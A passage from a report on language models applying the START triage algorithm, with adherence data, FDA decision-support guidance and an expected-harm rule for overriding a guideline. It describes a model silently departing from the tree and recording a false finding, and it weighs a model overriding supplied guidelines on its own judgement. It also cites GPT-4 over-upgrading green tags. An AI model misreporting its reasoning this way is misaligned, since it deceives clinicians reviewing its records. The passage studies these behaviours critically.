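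### How closely people follow START

People using START are much less consistent than it is supposed to make them. The meta-analysis covers 32 studies, mostly of simulated disasters, often with actors playing the casualties. In the 24 studies that reported overall results, people chose the reference colour 73% of the time. The pooled rates were 14% for overtriage and 10% for undertriage.

| Reference colour | Studies | Range across studies | Pooled share correct |
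|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 8 | 70% to 94% | 87% |
| Black | 5 | 58% to 98% | 85% |
| Red | 8 | 40% to 95% | 80% |
| Yellow | 8 | 49% to 87% | 66% |
| All | 24 | 27% to 99% | 73% |

The 73% averages very different results, and 22 of the 32 studies did not specify the reference standard. Most of the others used expert opinion. Experts do not always agree either, and the two specialists in the ChatGPT study, who worked from written cases, had a kappa of 0.81.

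Yellow is probably the hardest colour because any mistake on its five-question path changes the tag. If errors were independent, 66% accuracy would mean about 92% accuracy on each question.

The green result is harder to explain this way. A single question decides a green tag, yet people got 13% of these casualties wrong. Some of them may have promoted walking casualties who looked ill, as a clinician might with patient A. Others may have misjudged who could walk, or forgotten the rule. (GPT-4 did worse in 2023, matching 69% of green tags and 51% of yellow ones.)

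These figures measure agreement with a reference, so a deliberate departure counts the same as a mistake. The missing 27% is therefore not evidence that clinicians should depart from START for a quarter of casualties. To measure justified deviation, researchers would have to record the tree's outcome, the clinician's choice and the reason at the time, then have other clinicians judge the reason without knowing how the patient fared. *CancerGUIDE* marks non-compliance but doesn't show whether a departure was justified.

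### Flagging, departing openly and departing silently

A model that has START in its prompt and "registers" patient A's chest pain could produce any of these records:

| Behaviour | Narrated path | Final line |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the tree and flags a concern | Can walk: YES, GREEN | GREEN. Concern: chest pain, 34 breaths a minute. Reassess soon. |
| Departs openly | Can walk: YES, GREEN | RED. The tree gives GREEN. Changed because of chest pain and fast breathing. |
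| Departs silently | Can walk: NO. Breathing: YES. 30 or more: YES, RED | RED |

"Silently" describes only the record, not intent. The false "NO" could come from a reading error or from how ill the man sounds, and the record would look the same either way.

For a reviewer, the silent departure is the worst of these. If the red tag is a mistake, the record doesn't show the judgement behind it. If it is a good decision, nobody learns that START handles such patients badly. The record also contains the false finding that A cannot walk, which might lead someone to send a stretcher. Silent departures make every other record less useful too, because a reviewer who could have started with 10 open departures among 200 casualties must instead compare all 200 records with the casualties.

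In a single case, departing from the guideline silently could save someone. Patient A gets his red tag just as quickly, and a reviewer who mechanically reverses every open departure can't reverse one that is hidden. But as a policy, silence makes sense only if the model's judgement is better than the reviewer's, and silent departures destroy the evidence needed to find that out.

Following the tree and flagging a concern keeps the tags uniform and passes on what the tree leaves out. But someone has to read the flag, and in a disaster there may be nobody free to do so. Patient A then waits with the other green casualties. A cautious model might also flag far too many people. In a 2023 study, GPT-4 gave 31% of the 201 green vignettes a more urgent colour. A model that attached flags as freely would flag about 60 of them, and readers would soon start to ignore the flags.

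The main advantage of a model saying openly that it has departed from the guideline is that this works even if nobody reads the explanation. However, a coloured tag on a casualty's wrist has no room for the reason, so people who see only the tag may not know about the departure, even if it is in the record. The stated reason may also not be the real one, since the model wrote it along with the rest of the narration. Because the user asked for the tree's outcome, the model should at least state that outcome beside the new one.

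Flagging seems the better default for patient A, provided that a person reads the output before anyone acts on it. The strict START template has no field for remarks, so it doesn't allow flagging. Adding one line for concerns after the tag would fix this without affecting the path.

### A guideline that would harm the patient

START works as its designers intended with patient A, but it suits him badly. A guideline can also be wrong. If the branches of START's last question were swapped, patient D, whose only bad finding is that he does not obey commands, would be tagged yellow and might wait for hours with a head injury.

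The fault affects everyone who reaches that question, so flagging it on patient D's record is late. The useful response is to report the fault before triaging anyone. If the model raises the problem only at patient D, it could report that the tree gives yellow, explain that the branches look reversed, and leave the tag to a person.

Whether to override the tree when no person is available depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that the tree is wrong for this patient, *h* the harm of following it if it is wrong, and *c* the harm of overriding it if it is right, including the damage to uniformity. Overriding does less expected harm when *p* × *h* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which means:

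*p* > *c* / (*c* + *h*)

If leaving a correct tree does as much harm as following a wrong one, leaving is justified only when the tree is more likely wrong than right. If following a wrong tree does nine times as much harm, a probability above 10% that the tree is wrong is enough. Flagging a possible error takes only a few seconds of someone's attention, so it makes sense at a much lower probability.

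Estimating *p* is difficult because a model's memory can be wrong. A model that learned an older version of the guideline and followed its memory over the text would replace a current recommendation with an outdated one. When the model's recall is the only evidence against a supplied guideline, flagging the disagreement is usually safer than replacing the recommendation.

In practice, models may follow the supplied text too closely. Mo and colleagues found that their models rarely objected, even to trial reports about poisons, and they think it is unclear when safety should override faithfulness to the supplied evidence. Objecting openly avoids part of this dilemma, because the model can report what the text supports without recommending it.

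### Whether a written reason helps the clinician

Flags and open departures are useful only if clinicians respond to them sensibly. A written path could help a clinician catch a wrong tag. If the breathing line reads "26 a minute, 30 or more? YES", the error is visible. But a fluent path could also make the clinician less likely to check, especially if the error is an omission. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge in the same position, who sees a convincing but false account of a program's prediction.

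A trial has to measure these effects separately, because overall accuracy can hide them. The following invented figures assume that 90% of the tags are correct and that clinicians see either the tag alone or the tag with a written path.

| Invented figures | Tag alone | Tag with written path |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician accepts a correct tag | 90% | 96% |
| Clinician rejects a wrong tag | 70% | 60% |
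| Right decision overall | 88% | 92% |

The written path improves the overall result but makes clinicians worse at catching mistakes. Researchers who reported only the last row would count the written path as a success. To test narrations fairly, they would also need two kinds of wrong tags, some with an error visible in a line and some where every line looks correct. Most silent departures are of the second kind to a reader who cannot see the patient.

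Time pressure probably worsens automation bias, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) as people's tendency to rely too much on suggestions from an automated system. This bias can lead them to follow bad advice or to miss something because no prompt appeared. The agency states that the bias increases in urgent situations, when users have too little time to consider other information. It cites a 2004 engineering conference paper for this, so the claim is not evidence about language models or written rationales in particular.

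### What the FDA expects a clinician to be able to review

The FDA's guidance, issued on 6 January 2026 and reissued on 29 January, covers which decision-support software counts as a medical device and so falls under the agency's oversight. It is not binding, but it explains how the agency interprets the law. Software for health professionals avoids device status only if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that it must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

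START at a disaster would fail this criterion however good the narration was. The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet it, because a clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. One of its examples of a device is a stroke triage algorithm that indicates whether to transfer a patient to a major stroke centre. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, explains that the agency no longer considers time pressure under the third criterion but still does under the fourth. The boundary of "time critical" remains unclear, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out, but disaster triage surely falls within it.

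A single colour may also fail the third criterion, that software should support a professional's judgement rather than issue a specific directive. The agency intends not to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Software that fails the criteria can still be legal, but device rules apply to it.

For slower decisions, such as treatment for long-term back pain, a narrated path could supply much of what the guidance recommends:

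| What the FDA recommends providing | What a template like START's supplies |
|---|---|
| The medical information used as input | A quotation at each node the model reaches |
| How the logic applied to this patient | The test, the answer and the next node |
| Missing or unexpected data | NOT STATED |
| The guideline's date or version | Nothing, unless the prompt includes it |
| How developers built and validated the software | Nothing |

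The guidance doesn't appear to address whether a stated rationale must be faithful, so whether an unfaithful one could pass is a matter of interpretation and depends largely on what "basis" means. If it means a justification, an unfaithful rationale could pass when every statement in it is true and the statements lead to the recommendation. A clinician can check them against the guideline and the patient's record, and the recommendation is sound even if the model reached it another way.

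If "basis" means what produced the recommendation, the same narration fails. Some of the FDA's wording favours this reading. The FDA recommends identifying the inputs used to generate a recommendation. In one of its examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram is a device partly because the clinician has no information about the key variables that influenced the suggestions. If a narration cites a patient's breathing rate but the answer depended on something else, the clinician is given the wrong variable.

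On either reading, if the model silently departs from the guideline and misstates a finding, it defeats the purpose of the review, because the clinician would be checking a false account of the patient. An outer program's log is more useful for this review because the logged answers determine the recommendation.

The rules for language models may still change. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), it is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no current expectations. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that one problem it raises is how to weigh too much escalation against too little when software triages patients. Patient A presents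 that same choice, which START's designers settled for people who can walk by tagging them all green.
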